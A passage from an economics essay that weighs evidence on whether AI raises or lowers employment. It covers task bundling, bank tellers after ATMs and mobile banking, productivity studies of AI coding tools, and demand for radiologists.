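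Tasks also stay together when doing one makes a worker better at the other, as with the lawyer who keeps drafting to stay good at spotting flaws. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) suggests that programmers may find faults faster in code they wrote themselves, which would explain why coding and debugging are not separate jobs.

The remaining reason is responsibility. When a person signs a document drafted by AI and something goes wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the AI's work or the person's was at fault. Banks, regulators and clients want someone they can hold to account. An accountant who signs an audit carries that legal risk, which Garicano cites as one reason accounting is a strong bundle. But a rule that a person must sign does more to preserve the signing itself than the hours of work behind it. If one accountant can safely sign ten times as many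 AI-prepared audits, the profession will need fewer accountants unless it finds enough new clients.

Garicano's evidence includes official projections that the number of US accountants and auditors, now about 1.6 million, will grow by 5% through 2034 while the number of bookkeeping clerks falls by 6%. These are forecasts, so they can't confirm the theory. There is actual data for travel agents, whose employment is more than 60% below its dot-com peak, while their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano says that online booking took over the weak part of the job, and that the agents who remained moved into planning expensive trips for a fee. The remaining work may well have become more valuable, but part of the rise in average earnings may only reflect who left, as with the accounting clerks.

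Anyone can call a bundle strong after the job has survived, but Garicano acknowledged in the talk that there is little good research on which bundles will last. A fairer test would measure how much time and quality firms lose when they separate two tasks, then check whether those losses predict which jobs shrink. A bundle's strength may also change over time, because AI can reduce these losses by keeping records, summarising earlier work and passing it on.

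### When firms redraw jobs

Firms can also combine tasks that used to belong to different jobs. Demirer and colleagues show that a sequence of n steps can be divided into jobs in 2^(n−1) ways, so a ten-step process allows 512 designs. A broad job avoids handovers, but the employer pays for the worker's highest skill even during the easy steps. If AI shortens those steps or reduces the skill they need, the employer pays for less unused skill and broad jobs become cheaper. But AI can also weaken the case for a broad job, because a handover costs less when it takes a lower-paid worker's time.

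In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), a job's wage depends on its most expert task, and anyone who takes over half-finished work has to reconstruct what came before. Automation can then split a job or widen it, depending on the machine. If the machine has standard inputs and outputs, the firm can place it between two workers and split the job. If operating it requires knowledge of the case, the person who has that knowledge may take on more tasks.

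This can remove the junior role. Suppose a law partner's time costs $300 an hour and an associate's costs $100. Drafting a contract takes six hours, and a partner who hasn't done the drafting needs an hour to get to know the document. Using an associate therefore costs $900 ($600 for drafting and $300 for the partner's hour), compared with $1,800 if the partner drafts the contract. If AI cuts the drafting to one hour, using an associate costs $400 and having the partner draft it costs $300, so the partner does it. At these rates, using an associate is cheaper only when drafting takes more than an hour and a half.

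The partner still spends five hours on each contract, four on judgement and one on either reading the associate's draft or producing one with AI. The associate's six hours disappear. If orders grew 2.2-fold, total hours would return to their old level, but partners would work all of them. Gans finds more generally that the ties between tasks can protect the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. An occupation could therefore pass the Jevons test on total hours and still have no jobs for beginners.

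Redesign also complicates the wage studies, because researchers who assume that each job keeps its old boundaries may miss skills that become important only in the new one. An earlier version of Gans's paper argued that this assumption can even make a wage gain look like a loss, or the reverse. For instance, a hospital could ask its radiologists to oversee AI as well as advise other doctors, or it could hire a separate specialist for the oversight, and each choice would reward different people.

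Some early evidence suggests that employers are combining work. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, examined job postings on the freelance platform Upwork. Postings that involved AI included slightly more tasks than others. They also more often paired tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI, even when compared with projects that had a similar number of tasks. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same category and month.

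The higher budgets don't show that freelancers earn more per hour, because a broader project may take longer. Clients with larger projects may also be more likely to ask for AI skills. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both gain if businesses see AI as a source of freelance work.

### Cash machines and tellers

Bank tellers are the best-known case of a job that survived automation of its main task. The first US cash machine opened in 1969 at a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island, and the country had about 100,000 by 1990, according to Conversable Economist, a blog by the economist Timothy Taylor. *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) puts the bank's cost per transaction at 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at the counter.

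The average branch went from 21 tellers to about 13, yet Oks finds no prolonged fall in the total number of tellers between 1970 and 2010. The usual explanation, which he takes from Bessen and the economist David Autor, is that branches became cheaper to run because they needed fewer staff, so banks opened more of them. Autor reports that tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. Oks calls this "a classic case of the Jevons effect".

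Those figures alone don't show a Jevons effect, because the rise in urban branches that writers usually cite was too small to offset the fall in tellers per branch. A city with 100 branches and 21 tellers in each has 2,100 tellers. With 140 branches and 13 tellers in each, it has 1,820, or 13% fewer. It would need 162 branches to keep all its tellers. In energy economists' terms, the potential saving was 800 jobs and the actual saving was 280, so the rebound was 65%. The national total could still have grown if banks hired tellers outside the cities or if most of the growth came in other years.

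### How much deregulation contributed

Even the 65% depends on the false assumption that cash machines caused every new branch. Taylor points out that many states relaxed their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s, and Autor also mentions deregulation. Neither they nor Oks estimate how many branches banks would have opened without the machines.

Suppose deregulation alone would have given the city 20 of its 40 extra branches. Without cash machines, it would have had 120 branches with 21 tellers each, or 2,520 tellers. Compared with that, the machines removed 700 jobs, and the rebound they caused was 27%. If deregulation explains more than half the new branches, the rebound was even smaller.

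Looser branching rules and cash machines also reinforced each other, so their effects can't be fully separated. A bank with permission to open a branch is more likely to do so if the branch needs 13 tellers instead of 21. The old rules had also encouraged banks to install cash machines, which did not legally count as branches and could be placed where a bank could not open an office. Researchers could better estimate each effect by comparing states that changed their rules at different times but adopted cash machines at a similar pace.

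The case also differs from the simple version of the argument, in which customers buy more because the price falls. Banks could keep the savings from cash machines as profit or pass them on in lower fees. Much of the response came from banks, which used cheaper branches to reach more customers.

### Whether tellers' work became more valuable

As machines took over much of the cash handling, banks encouraged tellers to get to know customers and sell them credit cards, loans and investments. In *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, Lewis (2026) mentions some evidence that banks hired more tellers with college degrees and paid them more. This part of the tellers' history best supports the claim about harder and more valuable work.

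The change was probably modest. *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to the occupation, still lists the main duties as cashing cheques, taking deposits and counting cash. Tellers may recommend a product, but they refer interested customers to a colleague. The job typically requires a high school diploma and short on-the-job training. Its median pay in May 2025 was $43,030 a year, compared with $50,980 for all occupations.

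### Mobile banking and the branch

After 2010 customers increasingly banked on their phones. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* notes that the Check 21 Act of 2003 had helped make it possible to deposit a cheque without taking it to a bank. Customers who could pay bills, check balances and deposit cheques on a phone had little reason to visit a branch. Oks reports that the number of commercial bank branches per person has fallen by nearly 30% since its peak in 2009, and that Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

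Oks puts the number of full-time tellers at 332,000 in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. Official surveys of employers give much higher totals, starting with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*:

| Count of US tellers | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oks, full-time tellers | 332,000 (2010) | 164,000 (2022) | −51% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, survey of employers | 544,150 (May 2011) | 340,820 (May 2023) | −37% |

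The employer survey includes part-time jobs, which explains some of the gap but can't easily explain all of it. The Bureau says most tellers work full time, yet Oks's last figure is less than half the Bureau's. The timing also differs. More than half of the fall in Oks's figures came before 2016, but the Bureau still counted about 500,000 tellers that year. Both series show a large decline, but only the full-time count has halved.

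The choice of data series also affects whether US Vice President JD Vance was right to say that there are more tellers today than when the cash machine was created. Oks replies that there are far fewer. Lewis puts the number at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010, and the Bureau counted 339,200 in 2025. On those figures Vance is narrowly right, if the 1970 count used a similar definition. But the comparison leaves out the rise and steep fall in between, and the American workforce is now far larger. The Bureau expects teller jobs to fall by another 13% by 2035.

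Oks attributes the decline in tellers to the phone rather than to a delayed effect of cash machines, which had already spread across the country. He also rules out the 2008 financial crisis, since banks employed about as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007 and the decline continued after banks recovered. Most of the branches that closed were in wealthier areas, which adopted digital banking first. This fits his explanation well, but branches may also have closed for other reasons, such as bank mergers.

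Branch closures explain only part of the loss of teller jobs. Branches per person fell by less than 30%, and the total number of branches fell by even less because the population grew. The number of tellers fell by at least 37%, so the branches that stayed open must also have cut tellers. They had fewer visitors, and machines continue to take over tasks inside them. The Bureau expects video kiosks to let one teller serve customers at several locations, and more advanced cash machines to issue bank cards.

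During this decline, the median teller's hourly pay rose from $11.82 in May 2011 to $20.69 in May 2025, a 75% increase, well ahead of inflation. Low-wage workers in many other jobs also got large raises after the pandemic, so tellers' pay could have risen without the work becoming more skilled.

### Replacing a task or replacing the service

Oks concludes that cash machines replaced some of the teller's tasks, while the phone made the tasks irrelevant by removing the need for a branch. This distinction depends on how one defines the service. If the service is looking after people's money, the phone automated more of the same work as the cash machine, but if it is a visit to a branch, the phone replaced it. The second definition is more useful for tellers, because their new sales work, such as suggesting loans, depended on customers coming to the branch for something else.

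A strong bundle gives little protection against this kind of change. The costs that hold a job together arise when a firm divides the work between people and machines, so they don't affect a customer who goes elsewhere. In the law office, cheaper drafting creates more checking and negotiation only if clients keep hiring lawyers. A client who accepts a contract straight from an AI system removes the four hours of judgement along with the six hours of drafting. The client may get a worse contract, just as a bank customer may miss a teller's advice, but the lawyer still loses the work if the client is satisfied.

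Jobs with very few tasks can disappear without any such change in the service. The United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950, and Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) lists theirs among the jobs that technology ended. People kept making calls, but once equipment could connect calls automatically, an extra call created no extra work for an operator. Much the same happened to elevator operators once passengers could press the buttons themselves.

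## Software development under AI coding tools

Unlike telephone operators, who had one main task, software developers have many, and AI has very quickly sped up one of them, writing code. The Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) point out in *AI and Coder Employment* that computing and mathematical jobs accounted for more than a third of the queries in early data on the use of Anthropic's Claude, although only 3.4% of US workers hold such jobs. If the Jevons argument works for AI in offices, cheaper code should by now be leading to more finished software, more use of it and more work for developers.

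Developers save their work in small bundles called commits. When the work is ready, they submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the main program. From time to time the team packages the program as a release. The first widely used AI coding tools were assistants that suggested the next few lines of code. Newer agents carry out whole coding tasks.

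### More code but little more finished software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed this process at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They used about 300 million records of work, such as saved code, completed tasks and meetings, from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and trials took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes at firms that adopted it later or not at all, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. They found these effects:

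| Measure | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change |

All three increases in code were statistically significant for agents, but only the increase in commits was significant for assistants. A task counted as complete once its code was running in the product. The estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed tasks, so much of the extra code did not become extra software.

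Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review, which faster coding had turned into a bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

A count of completed tasks would understate progress if each task had become bigger. Chen and Stratton checked this by using machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average. This also directly tests whether developers moved on to harder work, but the test is limited because an hour-long fix may require far more experience than a week of routine changes. It would also miss harder work that teams don't record as tasks, such as deciding what to build.

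Employment did not change significantly either. For agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but if an eighth of a firm's staff are developers, it could lose a fifth of them and shrink by only 2.5%. For engineers alone, the estimates rule out only falls of more than 13.8%.

Stable employment is weak evidence of a Jevons effect here, because AI may have saved little labour in the first place. A firm that employs as many engineers as before and completes about as many tasks still pays about as much per task, so it has no saving to pass on to customers as a lower price that could raise demand. However, the data are also consistent with a larger saving. If completed work had risen by 12% and engineering staff had fallen by 13.8%, output per engineer would have grown by 30%.

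### How the gain shrinks before release

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found much larger effects on coding, but the effects on releases were also smaller than those on coding. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Developers who had adopted assistants, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone made 180% more commits, contributed to 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

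Developers may adopt a tool just before they get busy, which would exaggerate its measured effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect and the other raised commits by 23%, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the developer.

They explain the shrinking gain with a formula like the one Steele and Cruz used for software and analysts' time, applied at each stage of the work. With the values they estimated, and with no change in human effort, a stage's output grows by a factor of

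(0.75·U^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where U is the factor by which the output of the previous stage has grown. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which makes the incoming work and human effort strong complements. The table applies the formula to the measured effect of assistants on lines of code, and then to an unlimited supply of code:

| Stage | Measured effect of assistants | Formula | Formula with unlimited code |
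|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +228% | Unlimited |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +59% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +20% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +9% |

In this model, unlimited code would raise releases by barely more than the assistants did. To publish much more software, developers need help with the later stages too. Agents that work alongside them seem to provide some of that help, since they raised releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes on more of the later work. They call the model highly stylised and fitted it to a single set of results.

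### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the difference between 20% more commits and 180% more comes from how the researchers took averages. Demirer and colleagues averaged each developer's percentage change. If a hobbyist goes from one commit a week to two, and a professional goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Casual programmers did gain most in the data, where agents that work alongside developers raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active.

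Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including engineers who rarely or never used the tools. If 40% of a firm's engineers use AI and each produces 50% more, the firm produces only 20% more.

The type of company matters too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a business software company that did not limit spending on AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The average number each active developer submitted rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

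Other changes at the company may explain some of that growth. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month and estimated the gain associated with AI at 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%, neither of which was clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features and bug fixes per developer also grew. Developers worked on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that they later reversed did not rise.

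In a study by He and colleagues, pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had roughly doubled nine months later. They associate the growth with accumulated use, but could not separate the effect of use from that of improvements in the AI models. Demirer and colleagues think better models were the main cause. The gain for early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, jumped after a new model came out in late 2025. People who had adopted an assistant in 2022 saw no such growth while its model stayed the same. Firms that adopt AI late could catch up quickly if better models are the cause, but will need time if the cause is practice.

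The age of the code also matters. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This difference may help explain why earlier research found mixed results. He and colleagues cite experiments in which developers using AI finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster, and another in which experienced developers on open-source projects were 19% slower with early-2025 AI.

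The doubling at this company is compatible with Chen and Stratton's results, because a merged pull request is not yet a finished feature. The study by He and colleagues had no measure of how much the new code accomplished. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer, or about 8% of the median US developer's pay, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. These costs reduce the savings the company can pass on to customers.

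### Who reviews the extra code

Pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company relied increasingly on AI reviewers and later approved some changes automatically. Human review fell from 89% to 68% of pull requests, while AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

People still reviewed more code in total. If 68% of 3.1 times as many pull requests received a human review, about 2.4 times as many were reviewed as before, so cheaper code created demand for human checking at this company. But the share of pull requests in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, so reviews with comments grew by only about two-thirds. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, and approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers gave each change less attention on average, the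 reverse of the focus effect.

Pull requests that the company attributed to AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer. The AI pull requests needed no more rounds of revision, so the extra time may reflect closer attention from reviewers or a longer wait.

By April 2026, the lighter checking had not obviously reduced quality. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, and did not reverse a larger share of changes. These measures would miss security holes, outages and code that becomes expensive to maintain. The company may need more human reviewers if such problems appear later, and fewer if they don't, since in that case AI will have proved good enough to do more of the reviewing.

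### Whether anyone uses the new software

Developers have launched more new apps since AI coding agents arrived, but people don't seem to use more of them. Demirer and colleagues report that monthly launches on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome web browser more than doubled from their 2023 level, and launches on Google's app store stopped falling and partly recovered. But each month's new apps together attracted no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than before, and in some cases fewer.

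On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that few people are getting apps that suit them better. But more new apps may still have found an audience. If launches doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month, the number with at least ten ratings would have risen from 8,400 to 11,200 a month.

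The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. In either case, app stores are a weak test of the Jevons argument. Many apps were already free, so cheaper coding can't lower their price, and people have limited time to spend on their phones. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where Levie expects much of the new demand.

Updates to existing software show no clear jump either. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) examines packages of reusable Python code. Packages created after ChatGPT's release had about 13 updates in their first year, compared with six for those created in 2014. But the figure had already reached ten in 2019, before modern AI coding tools.

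### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe software work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that works for its users. AI compresses the middle layer, but they argue that better AI alone will not automate the other two. They are cautiously optimistic about demand for software engineers.

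They also examined prominent layoffs that companies or the press had attributed to AI. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs after more than tripling its staff during the pandemic. Snap cut about 1,000 after an investor campaigned for lower costs. Intuit cut about 3,000, and its chief executive denied that AI was the reason. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that give notice of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

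Companies may have reasons to hide AI's role from a state agency and to exaggerate it to investors. More importantly, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring, so the lack of AI layoffs is little evidence of how many developers firms will need.

AI is already doing some of the work in the outer layers of software development. At the company in He and colleagues' study, it took over much of code review, which is part of delivery, within months. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autonomous agents raised the number of pull requests by 72%. These agents plan a task, write the code and submit it, but a person still has to review the result. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that someone still has to choose the task and answer for the product. Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions partly supports this, since people usually decided what to do while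 Claude decided how.

Even if people still do all the work of deciding what to build and delivering it, each product takes them less time, so employment still depends on how much more software customers want.

### Developers' jobs, vacancies and pay

The United States had 1,905,400 jobs for software developers and testers in 2025, with median pay of $134,040 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The Bureau expects the number of jobs to grow 10% by 2035. Its forecast for developers alone has fallen. It previously projected a gain of 267,600 jobs, or 16%, between 2024 and 2034, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. It now projects a gain of about 175,000 between 2025 and 2035, based on the yearly figure in Wagedex's *software developers*.

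Developer vacancies fell sharply before coding agents existed. Crane and Soto report that openings on the job site Indeed fell by more than half during 2022 and 2023, then stayed mostly flat, and had begun to edge up by early 2026.

Several other changes affected technology companies at the time. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and spending shifted away from online services as the pandemic eased. Also from 2022, US tax law made companies spread deductions for research costs, including much of developers' pay, over several years. Employment in industries with many coders grew by 4.7% a year between February 2020 and October 2022, then fell by 1% a year. Crane and Soto calculate that the fall left employment about where it would have been had its pre-pandemic growth continued, which suggests that firms were correcting earlier overhiring.

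To look for a separate effect of AI, Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would be if coder jobs had grown as fast as other jobs in the same industries. A fall in demand for a whole industry should affect both this estimate and the actual number. The actual number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and about 1% a year afterwards. Relative to the estimate, growth slowed by about three percentage points a year, or roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated those jobs, partly because many of the people would have found other work.

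The comparison cannot rule out every other cause. When borrowing becomes expensive, a company may postpone new products and so hire fewer developers, but it still needs its sales and support staff. The tax change also affected developers more than most of their colleagues. A statistical test dated one break in the trend to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, although the gap widened noticeably only in mid-2024. When Crane and Soto used broader or narrower definitions of a coder, about half the results were no longer statistically significant.

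Crane and Soto's method also can't rule out a Jevons effect. If cheaper code helped software companies grow, the estimate would rise along with their other staff, and the method would show a loss for coders even if their numbers increased. When Crane and Soto tested the method on bank tellers, whose employment was roughly flat after 1980, it found a large negative shock because the rest of the banking workforce grew.

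Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, separated the effects of AI from those of the business cycle more convincingly. They studied 5,425 large firms that already paid for GitHub's business service. GitHub tended to offer its AI assistant, Copilot, when a firm's contract came up for review, and the review dates had been set before Copilot went on sale. Firms with earlier dates therefore tended to adopt it sooner, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom affected firms with early and late dates alike.

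Among firms that adopted Copilot because of the review date, hiring for technical jobs fell by 36%, with a wide 95% range of 3% to 65%. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45%, with no detectable change for juniors who manage computer systems. Hiring of accountants did not change, which is consistent with Copilot being the cause. Adopters were already growing before they bought Copilot, so a simple comparison would have suggested the opposite effect, with their software engineering staff growing by 1.8%.

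Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in departures or in the total number of technical staff after a year. But lower hiring eventually reduces headcount if people keep leaving at the same rate. In September 2022 the firms were hiring 2.46% of their total staff each month and losing 1.80%. If hiring of all staff fell by 36%, the monthly hiring rate would drop to 1.57%, below the departure rate, and a growing firm would start to shrink slowly. The study can't show whether the people these firms didn't hire found similar jobs elsewhere, and it mostly covers AI assistants from 2023 and 2024.

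There is no sign yet in developers' pay that their remaining work has become more valuable. Crane and Soto found no break in 2022 in the trend of coders' average wages. But as with the accounting clerks, the average depends on who is employed. Hiring fewer beginners raises it, so a steady trend could hide slower pay growth for developers at a given level of experience.

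## Radiology, translation, law and freelance work

Radiologists have worked with AI for longer than most software developers, and employers want more of them. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within ten years. In 2025 the average US radiologist earned $571,000, 9% more than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Slok and others therefore cite radiology as an example of the Jevons effect. They are right only if AI reduced the work of reading a scan and this led doctors to order more scans.

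### What image-reading AI does

US regulators have cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, most of which detect one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that about 60% of the models cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. Accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at hospitals that did not supply the training data. These limits apply to the tools in use by 2025, and newer general-purpose models may overcome some of them.

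Some of this software saves no time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because they have to check every flagged finding. Gregory Nicola, who chairs the economics commission of the American College of Radiology, writes that AI has not made reading much faster. A tool that saves no labour can't cause a Jevons effect, however quickly the number of scans grows.

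Breast screening is an exception. In some countries two radiologists read every mammogram. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) cites a trial in which one radiologist with AI performed as well as two without it, and reading work fell by 44%. In a UK trial, AI replaced the second reader and cut human reading by 46%. With savings like these, a programme would have to screen about 80% more women to keep its radiologists as busy as before. But screening programmes usually invite everyone in an age group at fixed intervals, so faster reading adds no mammograms unless the health service invites more people.

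Evidence from ordinary hospital work is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at a health system that introduced AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The software moved scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue. The number of scans rose by 16%, while the average time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours and patients' death rates barely changed. Radiologists read an average of 10.4 of these scans a month, up from 5.3.

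If those figures cover the same periods, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading such scans in any given month (1.16 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 0.59). Ten scans a month is a small part of a radiologist's work, so this doesn't mean anyone lost a job. The hospitals may have given these scans to fewer people. The study describes what happened after AI arrived and does not isolate AI's effect. Radiologists also overruled the software less often, rejecting 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% in the second, either because they had learned when to trust it or because they had started to defer to it.

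### More scans and slightly more radiologists

The best precedent for a Jevons effect in radiology is hospitals' switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s, before modern AI. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, Mousa reports. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%. If productivity everywhere had risen by the X-ray figure, that growth would have increased reading time per insured person by 26%. At the CT figure, reading time would have fallen by 19%. Whether reading time rose or fell therefore depends on the mix of scans.

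The clearest drop was in waiting times. The typical time to an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for emergency patients who had been sent home. A doctor is more likely to order a scan if the result will arrive in time to affect treatment. But scanners also became faster, so radiologists' productivity explains only part of the growth in scans.

The number of practising US radiologists rose by 12% between 2010 and 2022, from 34,328 to 38,306, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Most of that increase only kept up with population growth, as the number per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology reports growth of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023 and says that scan volumes grew faster. The share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, and the college suggests burnout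 as a possible reason. More scans per radiologist may make the job harder only by making it more tiring.

Radiologists' pay has risen faster than other doctors'. AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth* reports that physicians' average pay grew by about 3% in 2025, a third of the increase for radiologists. Mousa puts radiologists' pay 48% above its 2015 level, but US consumer prices rose by about a third over the same years, so the real gain was smaller.

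Employers had 7,469 openings for radiologists in May 2026, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. Radiologists take years to train, so when demand rises quickly, pay can rise even if the work requires no more skill than before.

### Why doctors order more scans

Population growth may be adding more to the demand for scans than ageing, which people often cite as the cause. Christensen, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055*, expect Americans to have 17–27% more scans in 2055 than in 2023, depending on the type of scan. Population growth accounts for 73–88% of the projected increase and ageing for the rest.

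That calculation can't measure the effect of cheaper scan reading, because it assumes people of a given age, sex and type of insurance will keep having as many scans as they do now. When Christensen and colleagues instead assumed that recent trends in scans per person would continue until 2030, their projections ranged from a 6% fall to a 45% rise.

Doctors also order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. In Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology*, a researcher reports that emergency departments ordered fewer scans for headaches in states that had reduced the risk of malpractice claims. More Americans had health insurance after the Affordable Care Act. Either change would affect the number of scans even if reading them took as long as before.

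The price of a scan depends little on how long it takes to read. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, sets its own fees. Nicola writes that in 2024 it cut the multiplier it uses to calculate them by 3.4%, largely to offset higher payments for office visits. So if a radiologist reads twice as fast, the scan doesn't get cheaper for Medicare or the patient. The practice keeps the saving, and patients benefit mainly if they get an appointment or a result sooner.

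Payment rules can spread software that creates work. From 2001, Medicare paid radiologists an extra $7 for each screening mammogram they read with an early form of computer-aided detection. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of US mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. Payment still determines which AI tools spread in medical imaging, and hospitals buy them to handle more scans, not to replace radiologists, according to a data company's report described in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

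Britain's need for more radiologists has not reliably led to hiring. Demand for CT and MRI scans grew by 8% in 2024 and the radiology workforce by 4.7%, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census*. *UK Radiology Workforce Gap Widens* reports that by 2025 the country was short of more than 2,300 full-time radiologists, or 32% of the number it needed. Yet 36% of radiology departments had a hiring freeze that year, up from 19% in 2024, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce*. The college represents radiologists and has an interest in showing a shortage, but the freezes suggest that budgets limited hiring more than a lack of patients did.

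### Rules and the rest of the job

US public insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a physician, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover its diagnoses. Mitchell Katz, who heads New York City's public hospital system, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes him and disagrees, arguing that AI is not ready. If Katz is right, some radiologists have jobs only because of these rules, and a change in the law could remove those jobs while the number of scans kept growing.

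Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job, which is why Garicano classes radiology as a strong bundle in the Markus' Academy talk. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images. If AI halved that time and changed nothing else, each scan would take 18% less of a radiologist's time, and 22% more scans would fill the hours saved. Radiologists who work remotely probably spend much more of the day reading images, so it would take a larger increase in scans to fill their hours.

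There is little evidence that AI has moved radiologists on to harder cases. Beger, Korchi and Agten call such a shift undocumented, although they conclude that complex work is becoming a larger part of the job. Each described the radiologist's job in 2035, and they disagreed about who would hold it. Korchi expects a larger profession. Beger, who works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging equipment, expects a smaller one with better jobs. Agten expects well-paid specialists for the hardest cases, others who perform procedures by hand, and a large remote workforce that checks AI reports for little more than a trainee's pay. The same software could lead to any of these outcomes.

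Some radiology practices have freed up time for difficult cases without using AI. The American College of Radiology describes help desks that handle routine interruptions for radiologists. It also warns that many departments lack the technologists who operate the scanners. Reading scans faster won't increase the number performed in those departments.

### Translation

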